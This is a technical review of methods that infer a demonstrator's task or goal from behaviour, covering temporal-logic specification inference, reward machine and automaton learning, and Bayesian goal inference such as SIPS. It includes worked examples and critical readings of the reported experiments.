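In the supervised version, someone labels each demonstration acceptable or unacceptable. A formula incurs the penalty if it accepts an unacceptable demonstration. If it rejects one, its weight is 2^n/(2^n − 1), which is 1.14 for three clauses and 1.03 for five, so adding clauses brings almost no reward. Unacceptable demonstrations therefore count mainly against formulas that accept too much.

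A demonstration that puts the spoon down first and gets everything else right tests whether the fork must come before the spoon. If it is labelled "unacceptable", the formula without the precedence incurs the penalty, and the order probably matters. If it is labelled "acceptable", the formula with the precedence incurs the penalty instead. A demonstration that fails because someone knocks over the centrepiece gives no information about the order of the cutlery. Labels therefore help most when someone deliberately demonstrates the uncertain case.

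### Sampling formulas

Eight pieces can form 394,353 different sets of chains. Combined with the choices of required pieces and the standing condition, these give about 200 million formulas, and the forest prior allows about 2.4 billion. Shah and colleagues therefore sample formulas with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move at random between hypotheses and sample the more probable ones more often.

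At each step, the program proposes a new formula. If the new formula scores higher than the current one, the program switches to it. Otherwise, it switches with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the current one. The share of steps spent on each formula approximates its posterior probability, and a robot can use the resulting distribution in planning.

Suppose the current formula requires the fork and the spoon in any order, and the proposed one adds "fork before spoon". If there are two demonstrations and both put the fork first, each contributes a factor of 2, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the program accepts the proposal. If one of them puts the spoon first, it incurs the penalty instead, and the program will almost certainly reject the proposal.

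The worked example by Shah and colleagues draws proposals from the prior and then compares posterior probabilities, which counts the prior twice. When proposals come from the prior, the comparison should use only the likelihoods.

### Waypoints and dinner tables

In the synthetic experiments, a simulated agent visited marked points on a plane and avoided threats, whose positions changed in every demonstration. It could skip any point that a threat covered. The true task had four points in a fixed order, five points, three of which had a fixed order, or five points in any order.

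When all the points had an order, Shah and colleagues compared clause counting with a likelihood that gives the same score to every formula a demonstration satisfies. That likelihood favoured simple formulas that fitted all the demonstrations but explained little, while clause counting recovered more of the true formula. When only three points had an order, the true formula was among the five most probable after ten or more demonstrations, with both the forest prior and the prior for sets of chains. When there was no order, the true formula was the most probable after ten demonstrations, which is consistent with the calculation that coincidences are rare by then. Inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

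In the dinner-table task, six people gave 71 demonstrations while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and the pieces. With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra clause, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Four demonstrations violated that clause.

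Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas in both settings, measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of clauses the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. If the inferred table-setting formula has all 12 true clauses and the false one about the fork, its similarity is 12/13, or 92%. If it instead has the 12 clauses with one precedence reversed, its similarity is 11/13, or 85%. A formula can therefore score above 90% and still contain a false constraint. They also report the best score among the five most probable formulas, which is generous because an observer who does not know the true formula cannot tell which of the five is best.

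They argue that extra precedences restrict the robot without making it do anything wrong. This is true when the robot sets the table itself, but if it used the formula to judge people, it would reject four of the 71 acceptable performances.

The extra clause is also hard to explain from the published description. Each of the 67 demonstrations that satisfy it adds one doubling in its favour. If a failure cancels four successes of a 13-clause formula, each of the other four demonstrations adds 64 doublings against it, 52 for the failure and 12 that the shorter formula gains there. The total is then 256 doublings against the clause and 67 in its favour, so the method should have rejected it.

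Shah and colleagues attribute the forest prior's extra precedences to a bias towards long chains, but under the published settings the prior seems to be biased against them. A full chain of four subtasks has a probability of 0.34 under the sets-of-chains prior and about 0.00014 under the forest prior. The 10,000 samples may have been too few for the program to settle. This could also explain why the forest prior failed to recover the order in the synthetic task with a full order, even after 30 demonstrations, because a program drawing from that prior would usually not propose the right chain once in 10,000 attempts. Alternatively, the code may differ from the description. The reviewer was right to ask for several repetitions of each experiment instead of one run.

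### Judging air-combat exercises

In the third test, which had no known formula to recover, Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat training missions, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each mission had achieved air superiority, destroyed its target within a set time, and kept friendly losses to 25% or less. The method had to infer formulas that reproduced these judgments, using propositions such as "a strike aircraft has been shot down". In each of four rounds, the researchers trained the method on 18 missions and tested it on the other 6.

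The table gives weighted F1 scores, which combine how many cases of each outcome a method finds with how many of its predictions are right, with 1 being a perfect score. The neural networks received the same propositions over time but did not have to produce a formula.

| Method | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
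| Specification inference, sets of chains | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

An earlier preprint of *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* compared the method only with recurrent networks, and the method did better on every objective. In the later comparison, the transformer does better than the method on two of the three objectives. With only 24 missions, the smaller gaps may be due to a single judgment.

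Specification inference has a clearer advantage when failures are missing from the training data. After training only on successes, the transformer classified every mission as a success, whereas specification inference identified 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures on the three objectives. It also seems to have misclassified many successes as failures, since its F1 score for air superiority was 0.44, slightly below the transformer's 0.50.

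A person can also read the inferred formulas and find the mistakes. The formula for limited losses correctly required that no more than 25% of friendly aircraft be lost. But it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters, which are both irrelevant to the objective. These events usually accompanied success, so clause counting favored formulas that included them. When the researchers fitted formulas to all 24 missions and scored them on the same missions, the F1 scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.96, but these scores do not measure how well the formulas would do on new missions.

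### No "or" between subtasks

The template's main limit for inferring goals with alternatives is that it has no "or" between subtasks. It can leave the order of two subtasks open, but it cannot represent that completing either one is enough.

Suppose a woman has tea and then a scone on Monday, and coffee with milk and then a scone on Tuesday. "Eventually tea" is false on Tuesday, and "eventually coffee" is false on Monday. The best formula the template allows is "eventually scone", which is also what a method that looks only for one end state would infer.

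The conditions help when something visible at the start determines the choice. If she drinks tea only when the coffee jar is empty, the method can include the clause "if the jar is empty, then eventually tea". A designer can also define a proposition "has a drink", which is true once she has tea, or both coffee and milk. The method could then infer that she needs a drink and a scone, in that order, but the designer would have to work out the alternatives beforehand.

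### Using the cost of a detour

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, allow "or" anywhere in the formula. They also learn only from successes, so they need another way to rule out formulas that are too permissive. They assume that the demonstrator tries to keep some quantity low, such as the length of her path, while satisfying the formula. If she takes a detour, they infer that the formula required it.

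She need not be perfect. The learner assumes that her cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible, where δ is known. If a candidate formula allows a path cheaper than her cost divided by 1 + δ, she would have had to be more wasteful than assumed, so the candidate is wrong. The search works as follows:

1. Propose a formula of the smallest possible size that all the demonstrations satisfy.
2. Search for a path that satisfies this formula and costs less than the bound.
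3. If there is such a path, add it to a list of paths that the true formula must reject, and propose another formula.
4. If no formula of this size is left, allow one more symbol. If no cheaper path exists for any demonstration, stop and return the formula.

In the kitchen grid, the tea and the coffee are each three steps from the starting square and two steps from each other. A woman fetches the tea and then the coffee, which takes five steps. With δ at 0.2, the learner keeps a candidate goal only if the shortest path that satisfies it takes at least 5/1.2, or about 4.2, steps. It rejects "tea or coffee", which can be satisfied in three steps, and keeps "tea and coffee", which requires five.

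"Tea, then coffee" also requires five steps, so the learner cannot tell from this demonstration whether the order matters. Now suppose she starts on the square to the left of the coffee and still fetches the tea first. This takes five steps, whereas fetching the coffee first would take only three. A single demonstration from this square is therefore enough for the learner to reject "tea and coffee" in favour of the fixed order.

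The two methods therefore make opposite mistakes about order. Clause counting adds an ordering constraint whenever the demonstrations happen to agree on one. Chou and colleagues' search looks for the shortest formula, so it can miss a real constraint that takes the demonstrator no extra effort to follow. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. In one floor plan, the required order was also the most efficient, and the search missed the rule that the coffee machine comes before the goal. It recovered the full task after one more demonstration, in a floor plan where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine.

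In another experiment, a person in virtual reality gave two demonstrations of a robot arm pressing a tap, picking up a cup and taking it to a customer while keeping the cup upright. The search found the exact formula on its third proposal. Both demonstrations passed through an irrelevant region, but the search left it out of the formula because passing through it took no extra effort. With each demonstration, clause counting would have doubled the odds of including that region.

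Chou and colleagues can also learn where the relevant regions are, which Shah and colleagues have to specify in advance. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any locally optimal path satisfies. Under these conditions, if a small change would improve the path, some constraint must forbid it, so a bend in an otherwise straight path gives information about the edge of a region. From four demonstrations of a simulated quadrotor inspecting a building, their method recovered the regions, the formula and the weights in the cost function together in 44 minutes.

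In exchange, the learner needs a cost function whose form, at least, is known, a value for δ, and a planner that can search for cheaper paths under every candidate formula. Each of the three proposals for the robot arm took 30 minutes. The learner is guaranteed to find the shortest consistent formula only if the planner always finds a cheaper path when one exists, and the planner used for complex robots does not meet this condition. When the cost weights are also unknown, the general search may never finish.

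The results depend heavily on δ, which was 0.7 in the robot-arm experiment. With that value in the kitchen, the bound for a five-step path falls to 2.9 steps, so "tea or coffee" remains a candidate, as does "tea and coffee" when she starts beside the coffee. But if δ is too low, she walks past the window each morning because she likes the view, and the cost counts only steps, the learner will treat the window as part of her task. The method also returns a single formula without a probability, so its output would not show that the window was a doubtful inference.

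## Recovering a task automaton from behaviour

Shah and colleagues fixed the form of the formula in advance, and Chou and colleagues had to know what the demonstrator was trying to minimize. An observer can also try to infer the reward machine directly, without seeing the rewards or the machine's current state. The main evidence is that the demonstrator acts differently in the same place depending on what happened before.

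### The same hall, before and after

A woman moves along a row of three squares: room A on the left, a hall in the middle and room B on the right. She starts in the hall and moves one square at every step, so from either room she can only go back to the hall. Her goal is to visit A and then B. After that, she wanders, turning left and right equally often.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and τ is 1. At the start, she can finish in three steps by turning left or five by turning right, so she turns right with probability 0.12. After visiting A, she can finish in one step by turning right or three by turning left, so she turns right with probability 0.88. An observer who ignored her history would see her turn left and right about equally often and might conclude that she had no goal.

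| Squares visited so far | Probability that she turns right |
|---|---|
| Hall | 0.12 |
| Hall, B, hall | 0.12 |
| Hall, A, hall | 0.88 |
| Hall, A, hall, A, hall | 0.88 |
| Hall, B, hall, A, hall | 0.88 |
| Hall, A, hall, B, hall | 0.50 |

Her choices depend only on where she is and which state the machine is in. If she acts differently in the same square after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. The table has three different probabilities, so the machine has at least three states. If it has exactly three, we can also work out which histories led to the same state. "Hall, B, hall" has a different probability from the histories at 0.88 and the one at 0.50, so it must share a state with "hall".

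Two histories can be followed by the same behaviour even if they lead to different task states. In room A, for example, the demonstrator has only one possible move, whatever she still has to do.

### Finding the smallest machine that fits

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The observer needs a model of the environment, the proposition that holds in each place (such as "in room A"), and an upper limit on the number of machine states. The observer also needs a prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action in each place after every possible sequence of propositions up to some length.

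They assume that the demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. Because of the bonus, she tries every action now and then, so every history that the environment allows occurs sooner or later. The algorithm has five steps:

1. List all pairs of histories after which she acts differently in the same place. Shehab and colleagues call these pairs negative examples.
2. Start with a machine that has one state, and create a yes-or-no variable for every possible arrow: "proposition k leads from state i to state j".
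3. Ask a solver for values that give every state exactly one arrow per proposition and make the two histories in each negative example end in different states.
4. If there are no such values, add a state and try again.
5. Once a machine fits, use ordinary IRL to find rewards for its arrows that make the observed behaviour optimal.

A three-state machine for the row of squares has 27 variables, and there are 3^9, or 19,683, ways to draw its arrows. One state is too few because "hall" and "hall, A, hall" differ, and two are too few because the table has three different probabilities.

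The observer can also require non-stuttering, which means that if a proposition leads into a state, repeating that proposition does not lead out of it. How long she stays in a room then does not affect the task. If machines that differ only in the names of their states count as one, only two of the 19,683 machines meet this condition and fit all histories of up to five squares. They differ in what happens if she goes back to A after finishing. In one the task stays finished, and in the other she wants B again. The history "hall, A, hall, B, hall, A, hall" distinguishes the two, so the observer needs histories of seven squares.

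Without the non-stuttering condition, six machines fit the histories, however long they are. Five of them sometimes change state when the hall appears twice in a row, which never happens here because she moves at every step. All six predict the same behaviour in this row of squares, but their predictions would differ in a building where she could stand still.

### Which machines stay indistinguishable

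Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if they produce the same action probabilities after every history the environment allows. Even unlimited observation in that environment cannot distinguish such machines, so an observer can at best recover one of them.

Machines that differ only in the names of their states are policy-equivalent, and so are machines that give the same rewards for every sequence of propositions. With a single state, policy equivalence reduces to the ambiguity of ordinary rewards. Policy equivalence also depends on the environment. If no route leads from the garage to the garden, the behaviour gives no evidence about an arrow that requires visiting the garden straight after the garage, and two machines that differ only in this arrow could lead to different behaviour in another house.

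If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u, histories of length |S| × u² are guaranteed to be enough to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side. At each moment, the environment's state and the states of the two machines form one of at most |S| × u² combinations. A longer history must therefore repeat a combination, and cutting out everything between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any pair of long histories that would rule out the candidate can be shortened in this way to a pair that also rules it out.

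In the row of three squares, the formula gives a guaranteed length of 3 × 3², or 27, although histories of seven squares were enough. An observer can stop before reaching the guaranteed length if all the machines that still fit are policy-equivalent. Observers will usually have to stop early, because there are far too many histories of that length to check.

### Patrolling rooms and stacking blocks

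Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. In the first, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 squares and sometimes slips into a neighbouring square. The second adds a hallway between the rooms. In the third, a robot has to stack three blocks on three piles to form three given arrangements, one after another. In the last, the robot has to form two arrangements in order while avoiding a third.

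| Task | States in the world | History length used | Length that guarantees success | Machines found, apart from renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 6 | 256 | 1 |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | 1 |
| Stacking in order | 60 | 9 | 540 | 1 |
| Stacking with a forbidden arrangement | 60 | 8 | 960 | More than 1,000 |

The guaranteed lengths come from the formula, with the size of the true machine as the limit. The hallway makes the world smaller but requires longer histories, because the shortest route to the third room is now A, hall, B, hall, C instead of A, B, C.

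In the patrol task without a hallway, the non-stuttering condition cut the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264, because the observer can drop histories that differ only in how long the agent stays in one place. The solver's time fell from 7 seconds to 0.8, and writing out the constraints sped up even more.

In the last task, the robot behaves the same way after success and after failure. If it completes both arrangements, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. Shehab and colleagues attribute the thousand machines to this ambiguity. The limit of four states probably added to the number, because three states were enough and a spare state can have many arrows that the data do not test. When they set the limit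 to three, only one machine remained, apart from renaming. A machine of that size can use a single final state for both success and failure and distinguish them by the rewards on the arrows that lead there.

All four tests gave the algorithm exact action probabilities, which no real observer has. If the woman in the hall is careless (τ = 4), she turns right with probability 0.38 before visiting A and 0.62 afterwards. An observer would need to see her in the hall about 30 times after each history for the difference to be twice its standard error. The observer also has to compare many pairs of histories, and some will differ by chance. The solver treats every listed difference as certain, so a single false one can force an extra state into the machine or rule out the true machine.

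The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), also covers the case where the observer must estimate probabilities from a limited set of trajectories. It adds tests with a robot arm moving through a continuous space and with data from real mice.

Even exact probabilities cannot show whether the demonstrator needs memory because the task requires it or because, like the student at the food trucks, she cannot see everything. A woman who looks for her keys in A, doesn't find them and goes on to B makes the same turns in the hall as a woman who wants to visit A and then B. The algorithm would attribute both turns to the order of the task.

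### Learning from observed rewards is easier

Most work on learning reward machines belongs to reinforcement learning, where the learner receives the rewards. In the row of squares, such a learner would get nothing for entering B at the start and 1 for entering B after A. The learner can tell from these two walks that visiting A changes the reward for B, even if it walks at random.

An observer of demonstrations has no such record. He has to infer from the woman's turns that B is worth more after A, which requires an assumption about how she chooses and enough observations to estimate probabilities. He may also be left with more possible machines. A learner that received the rewards in the last stacking task could tell the two endings apart at once.

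A learner that acts can also correct its machine as it goes. In *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), the agent starts with recorded experience, finds a machine that fits it and trains with that machine. When the agent observes something that the machine did not predict, it adds the episode to its records and looks for a better machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) extends this approach to sensors that sometimes misreport which propositions are true. Its agents did about as well as agents with handmade machines. This success does not apply to inference from demonstrations, because a passive observer cannot try out an action to see what reward it brings.

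### Learning the propositions as well

In April 2026, the same three researchers dropped the assumption that the observer knows which proposition holds in each square. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, the observer starts from the probability of each action after every sequence of squares. The solver has extra variables of the form "square k has proposition p" and looks for a machine and an assignment of propositions that together separate all the negative examples. If replacing one square with another in a history never changes what the demonstrator does next, the two squares can share a proposition.

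The method does not name the propositions it recovers. It can find that the bottom right square matters, but a person has to work out that the parcels are there. The guaranteed history length is still |S| × u², but there are far more histories to compare, because there are more sequences of squares than of rooms.

The observer therefore chooses which histories to ask about. He begins with all short histories and collects machines that fit them. He then looks for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same square and that lead to the same machine state in half of these candidates and to different states in the other half. He asks how the demonstrator would act after each history in the pair. If she would act differently, he can rule out the candidates in which the states are the same. If she would act the same way, he can rule out neither half, because she may act the same way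 in different states. He repeats this with histories one step longer each time.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks in grids of 16 squares, where the robot occasionally slipped. In the warehouse task, the robot moved back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous squares. Given all histories of up to nine squares, the solver recovered the true machine and grouped the squares correctly. The active version started with histories of up to three squares. More than 150,000 candidates fitted these histories, so the researchers kept 10,000, compared 100 at a time and allowed 250 queries for each added step. The active version found the true machine in all 15 trials by the time the histories were 12 squares long. Random queries had made almost no progress by length 20.

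In the other task, the four-room patrol, the active version started with 1,152 candidates. It found the true machine by length 13 in about 97% of 30 trials when it compared 200 candidates at a time, and in 83% when it compared 100. Random queries still left 378 candidates on average. The table compares the active version with a search through all histories.

| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
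|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The savings depend on the observer being able to find out what the demonstrator would do after any history he chooses. With a simulated robot, he can look up a probability. With a person, he would have to lead her along a route of up to 13 squares, see what she does next, and repeat this often enough to estimate each action's probability. The patrol task could require 1,750 such comparisons, at 250 pairs for each length from 7 to 13.

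The active search also stops only when the remaining machines differ only in names. It might never stop for a task like stacking with a forbidden arrangement, where different machines predict the same behaviour. The researchers suggest testing for policy equivalence instead, and describe the method as a foundation, not yet a practical tool.

Their survey of earlier methods for learning reward machines from demonstrations lists mostly methods for single-stage tasks, apart from their own 2025 work. Sheng and colleagues' recurrent network also works from behaviour alone, but it produces no task diagram that a person could check.

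### Turning surprise into labelled examples

A person may give only one or two demonstrations, far too few to estimate probabilities after every history. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* compensates by favouring small automata. It infers a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has states and arrows like a reward machine but no rewards. A DFA specifies a task by marking some states as accepting, and a trajectory fulfils the task if it ends in one of them.

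Finding a small DFA that agrees with a list of successes and failures is an old problem with good solvers. Unlabelled demonstrations don't come with such a list, so the search guesses one and keeps revising it. It uses surprise, the negative logarithm of a demonstration's probability under a candidate task. A step with probability 0.88 adds 0.13 to the surprise, while a step with probability 0.12 adds 2.1. A large addition suggests that the candidate is missing something.

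Suppose the woman in the hall gives one demonstration, walking to A, back through the hall and on to B. The search could then run as follows:

1. The first candidate is "reach B", which makes her first step to the left surprising. Walking straight to B would have been more probable. To make that alternative less attractive, the search labels it a failure.
2. The smallest automaton that fits this label accepts nothing at all, so every move is equally probable. Labelling her own walk a success makes her moves more probable.
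3. The smallest automaton that fits both labels requires only A. Once she has been there, going on to B is no better than turning back, so the search labels a walk that visits only A a failure.
4. The automaton with the fewest arrows between different states that fits all three labels is "A, then B".

In general, the search can make a demonstration less surprising in two ways. It can label as failures the successful paths that the demonstrator passed up, or it can label as successes the failed paths that could have followed from what she did. To decide where to intervene, it calculates how much the total surprise would change if leaving the demonstration at a given point became slightly more or less valuable. It then samples a path that leaves the demonstration at one of the points with a large effect. (As printed, the sampling formula has a minus sign that would favour points with a small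 effect. This looks like a slip, since the worked example uses the point with the largest.)

Each candidate's score is its size plus the total surprise. A lower score means a higher posterior probability, under a prior that falls exponentially with size, as in Act. The search always keeps a change that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it, but less often as time goes on. At regular intervals it returns to one of the best sets of labels so far, so it can undo a bad guess about a label.

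The calculation assumes that no two actions available in the same place have the same effect. If two do, the search may treat one as chosen by the demonstrator and the other as rejected, and give a path the opposite of its correct label. To address this, the paper treats all the actions at a point as interchangeable until some candidate task assigns them different values.

### One slip into the water

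The researchers tested the search on a version of the recharging task with all three rules, about lava, charging and drying off. The task took place in an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushed the agent down with probability 1/32. In one demonstration, the agent went straight to a charger. In the other, it slipped into water, detoured to a drying tile and then headed towards a charger.

In the easier test, the search started with the rules about lava and charging and used only the second demonstration, cut off before the agent reached the charger. It found a probable automaton within six rounds. In the harder test, it used both full demonstrations, and the candidates were all DFAs over four tile colours. There are about 69 billion ways to draw such an automaton with four states, though many are equivalent. After about 15 rounds, the search found the rule that touching lava makes success impossible,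 and the score improved sharply.

In both tests, the best automaton included the rule that the agent has to dry off before recharging. The researchers compared their search with one that tried automata in order of size and with a version of their own that picked the points to change at random. Their search found probable automata in fewer rounds than either alternative, but the differences in running time were smaller. On the harder test, it took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for the search by size and 764 for the random version. On the easier test, it took 353 seconds, compared with 820 and 464.

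This is good evidence that surprise helps guide the search, but it comes from one grid and one task. The researchers also made the problem easier by removing blank tiles from the labelled examples and merging repeated colours, which has much the same effect as the non-stuttering condition. They set the agent's rationality by hand.

The learned automata differed from the true one in which paths they accepted after a visit to one of the tile colours. Because of the grid's layout and a planning limit of 15 steps, nothing after such a visit made a difference, so automata with different rules for that case often had exactly the same score. The search then chose between them by size or by chance. The paper gives a simpler example of the same limit. If the grid contains no lava, no demonstration in it can show an observer that the agent must avoid lava.

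## Searching goal spaces too large to list

The table shows the number of Act expressions with one to four operators, calculated with the earlier formula. The brackets can be placed in 1, 2, 5 and 14 ways, respectively.

| Objects | One operator | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 486 | 10,935 | 275,562 |
| 10 | 300 | 18,000 | 1,350,000 | 113,400,000 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 144,000 | 21,600,000 | 3,628,800,000 |

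A program that scores 1,000 goals per second would take about five minutes to score the goals in the last column for 3 objects, 32 hours for 10, and 42 days for 20. Merging expressions that have the same intentions shortens the list, but it still grows exponentially with the number of operators, because with n objects and k operators, expressions that use only Then give n^(k+1) different goals.

Scoring a single goal can also be slow. The observer can reuse one MDP solution per object on the kitchen floor, but not in a building with locked doors, where picking up a key changes which routes are open. The observer may then have to plan separately for each goal.

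### A demonstrator who plans only partway

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) reduce the computation needed to score each goal by assuming that the demonstrator plans only some way ahead, goes to a promising spot and plans again from there.

In their model, she considers possible future states one at a time, picking each with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). Here f is the cost of reaching the state plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, so she prefers states with a low f. This is the softmax again, with γ in place of τ. After each state, a random check passes with probability 0.95, and she stops planning at the second failed check, which gives an average of 38 states. She then follows the route to the last state she picked, and plans again when she arrives or when something unexpected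 happens.

This model can explain failures that an agent with a complete plan would avoid. In one of the test mazes, each key opens one door, and the blue gem is behind more than one door. The agent uses its first key on the nearest door and gets stuck. It could easily make this mistake if it had planned only part of the route, whereas planning the whole route would have led it to collect the other keys first.

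The algorithm, sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), works as follows:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each with a goal from the prior and an empty plan.
2. When a new observation arrives, simulate more planning for any hypothesis whose plan has run out or did not foresee the current state.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under its plan.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the current one in proportion to weight, so that good hypotheses get copies and poor ones disappear.
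5. Try changing some hypotheses, either by switching to a goal close to the current state or by replanning from about the point where the predicted path left the observed one. Accept or reject each change with an MCMC rule.

A goal's share of the total weight approximates its posterior probability. The fifth step can bring back a goal that the fourth step dropped too early.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which computes a softmax policy for every goal and then applies Bayes' rule. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first given three quarters of the path, followed by its average computing time per step. For the last column, the researchers supplied Bayesian IRL in advance with the states the demonstrator would visit.

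| Task | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, path known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67, 2.6 s | 0.92, 0.16 s | 0.86, 0.12 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74, 0.86 s | 0.33, 154 s | 0.80, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 0.91, 4.2 s | 0.56, 64 s | 0.96, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 0.87, 28 s | 0.05, 1,069 s | 1.00, 6.0 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance on the maze and the server attacks because it could not work through enough of the states. When it was given the path, it beat SIPS on all four tasks at this point, though SIPS had been ahead earlier in the path on three of them. The main advantage of SIPS here is therefore that it needs less computation. The simulated demonstrators who made mistakes also planned exactly as SIPS assumes. On paths from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of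 the time with the blocks.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the maze and judged the goal every six steps. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's estimates and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, even though Bayesian IRL was given the path in advance. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which only the blue gem required. People's judgments and SIPS's estimates shifted to the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL still gave the yellow gem a high probability because it treats undoing a step as an ordinary mistake.

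However, SIPS does not shorten the list of goals. The accuracy tests used ten hypotheses for each possible goal and left out the fifth step, so they did not test whether SIPS could find a goal missing from its set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the restriction to finite sets of goals as a limitation.

### Letting the scene suggest goals

Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle thinks of tea without going through every possible goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* adds this kind of guessing to SIPS. After each action, the algorithm proposes N new goals that would continue what the demonstrator has just done. It scores them against the whole path so far, adds them to the existing hypotheses, and samples N hypotheses from the combined set in proportion to their weights.

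Some goals come to mind more easily than others, and the algorithm has to correct for this. It gives each new hypothesis the weight

prior × likelihood / probability of proposing it

Suppose a woman has put coffee in a cup, and the goals "coffee and milk" and "coffee and sugar" have equal priors. The observer proposes the milk goal with probability 0.8 and the sugar goal with probability 0.2, so about eight of ten proposals will be for milk and two for sugar. Her next step has probability 0.1 if she wants milk and 0.4 if she wants sugar. If the observer weighted each proposal by its likelihood alone, the totals would tie, at 8 × 0.1 and 2 × 0.4. The correction divides each likelihood by the proposal probability, so each milk proposal gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 and each sugar proposal 0.4/0.2. The totals are then 1 and 4, which gives sugar a probability of 80%, as Bayes' rule requires.

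*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* instead puts a cue into the prior by assuming that people are more likely to pursue goals close to them. This changes what the observer concludes, whereas using the cue to propose goals only changes how quickly the observer reaches a conclusion, provided the inference corrects for how the goals were proposed.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. A model of common letter sequences proposes words that complete the latest tower, or words that use a block the agent seems to be uncovering. If the agent puts I on top of N and K, the model may propose "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because the agent would have to take the T off again to spell it.

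In the experiment, 100 people each watched 8 of 16 scenes and typed in as many guesses as they liked, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never changed their guesses or never removed any. They then measured how much the distribution of people's guesses overlapped with each model's, where 1 is complete agreement. The overlap was 0.33 to 0.36 for the new algorithm, 0.31 for scoring every possible word, and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals without scoring. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44.

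These differences are small, but the evidence is clearer in scenes where the obvious guess was irrational. In those scenes, both people and the new algorithm were considerably more accurate than proposals alone, which suggests that people check their guesses against what the agent did. The algorithm matched people best when N was only 2.

The next table compares the methods' speed and the average probability they gave the true word. All the methods that scored words used the same fast planner.

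| Method | Seconds per action | Probability of the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Score every word | 7.3 | 0.153 |
| Propose and score, N = 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Propose and score, N = 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 |
| Propose only, N = 50 | 0.003 | 0.146 |

The approximate method beats the exact one, perhaps partly because overconfidence can raise scores on this measure. If two words really have probabilities of 60% and 40%, an observer who reports these figures gives the true word 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, on average. An observer who always reports certainty in the first word gives the true word 0.6 on average. A method that leaves out unlikely words can therefore score higher without estimating the probabilities more accurately.

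A single run with few hypotheses is also unreliable. With N = 2, the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.22 across runs, larger than its average. With N = 50, the standard deviation was 0.05.

### Networks that predict goals

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the goal directly. *GOALNET* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses 1,117 examples to train and test one. Each example pairs a written instruction with a person's demonstration in a simulated kitchen or living room. The network receives the instruction, the objects in the room and their relations, and the propositions it has already predicted. It then predicts one proposition to make true and one to make false. A planner finds actions that achieve this, and the cycle repeats until the network predicts no further change.

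For "fill water in mug", the network predicts that the robot is holding the mug and is near the sink, that the mug is on the sink, and that the tap is on. These predictions include intermediate steps because the training labels are all the changes between one state and the next. They are enough to carry out the instruction, but they don't separate the person's goal from the steps used to reach it.

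The network achieved all the required changes in 47% of test cases, compared with 37% for an earlier system built on hand-designed features. The network's success rate rose to 56% when Sharma and colleagues also used the full planner during training, but training took 13 times as long.

Zhou and Small (2021) attempted something similar for navigation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*. They used adversarial IRL, in which a network learns to tell demonstrations from a robot's own attempts, and the network's score serves as the robot's reward. Both the score and the robot's policy depend on a written instruction, such as directions through a building. The robot stopped within three metres of the right place in 53% of tests in familiar buildings and 36% in new ones. Practising in the new buildings, without demonstrations there, raised the second figure to 49%.

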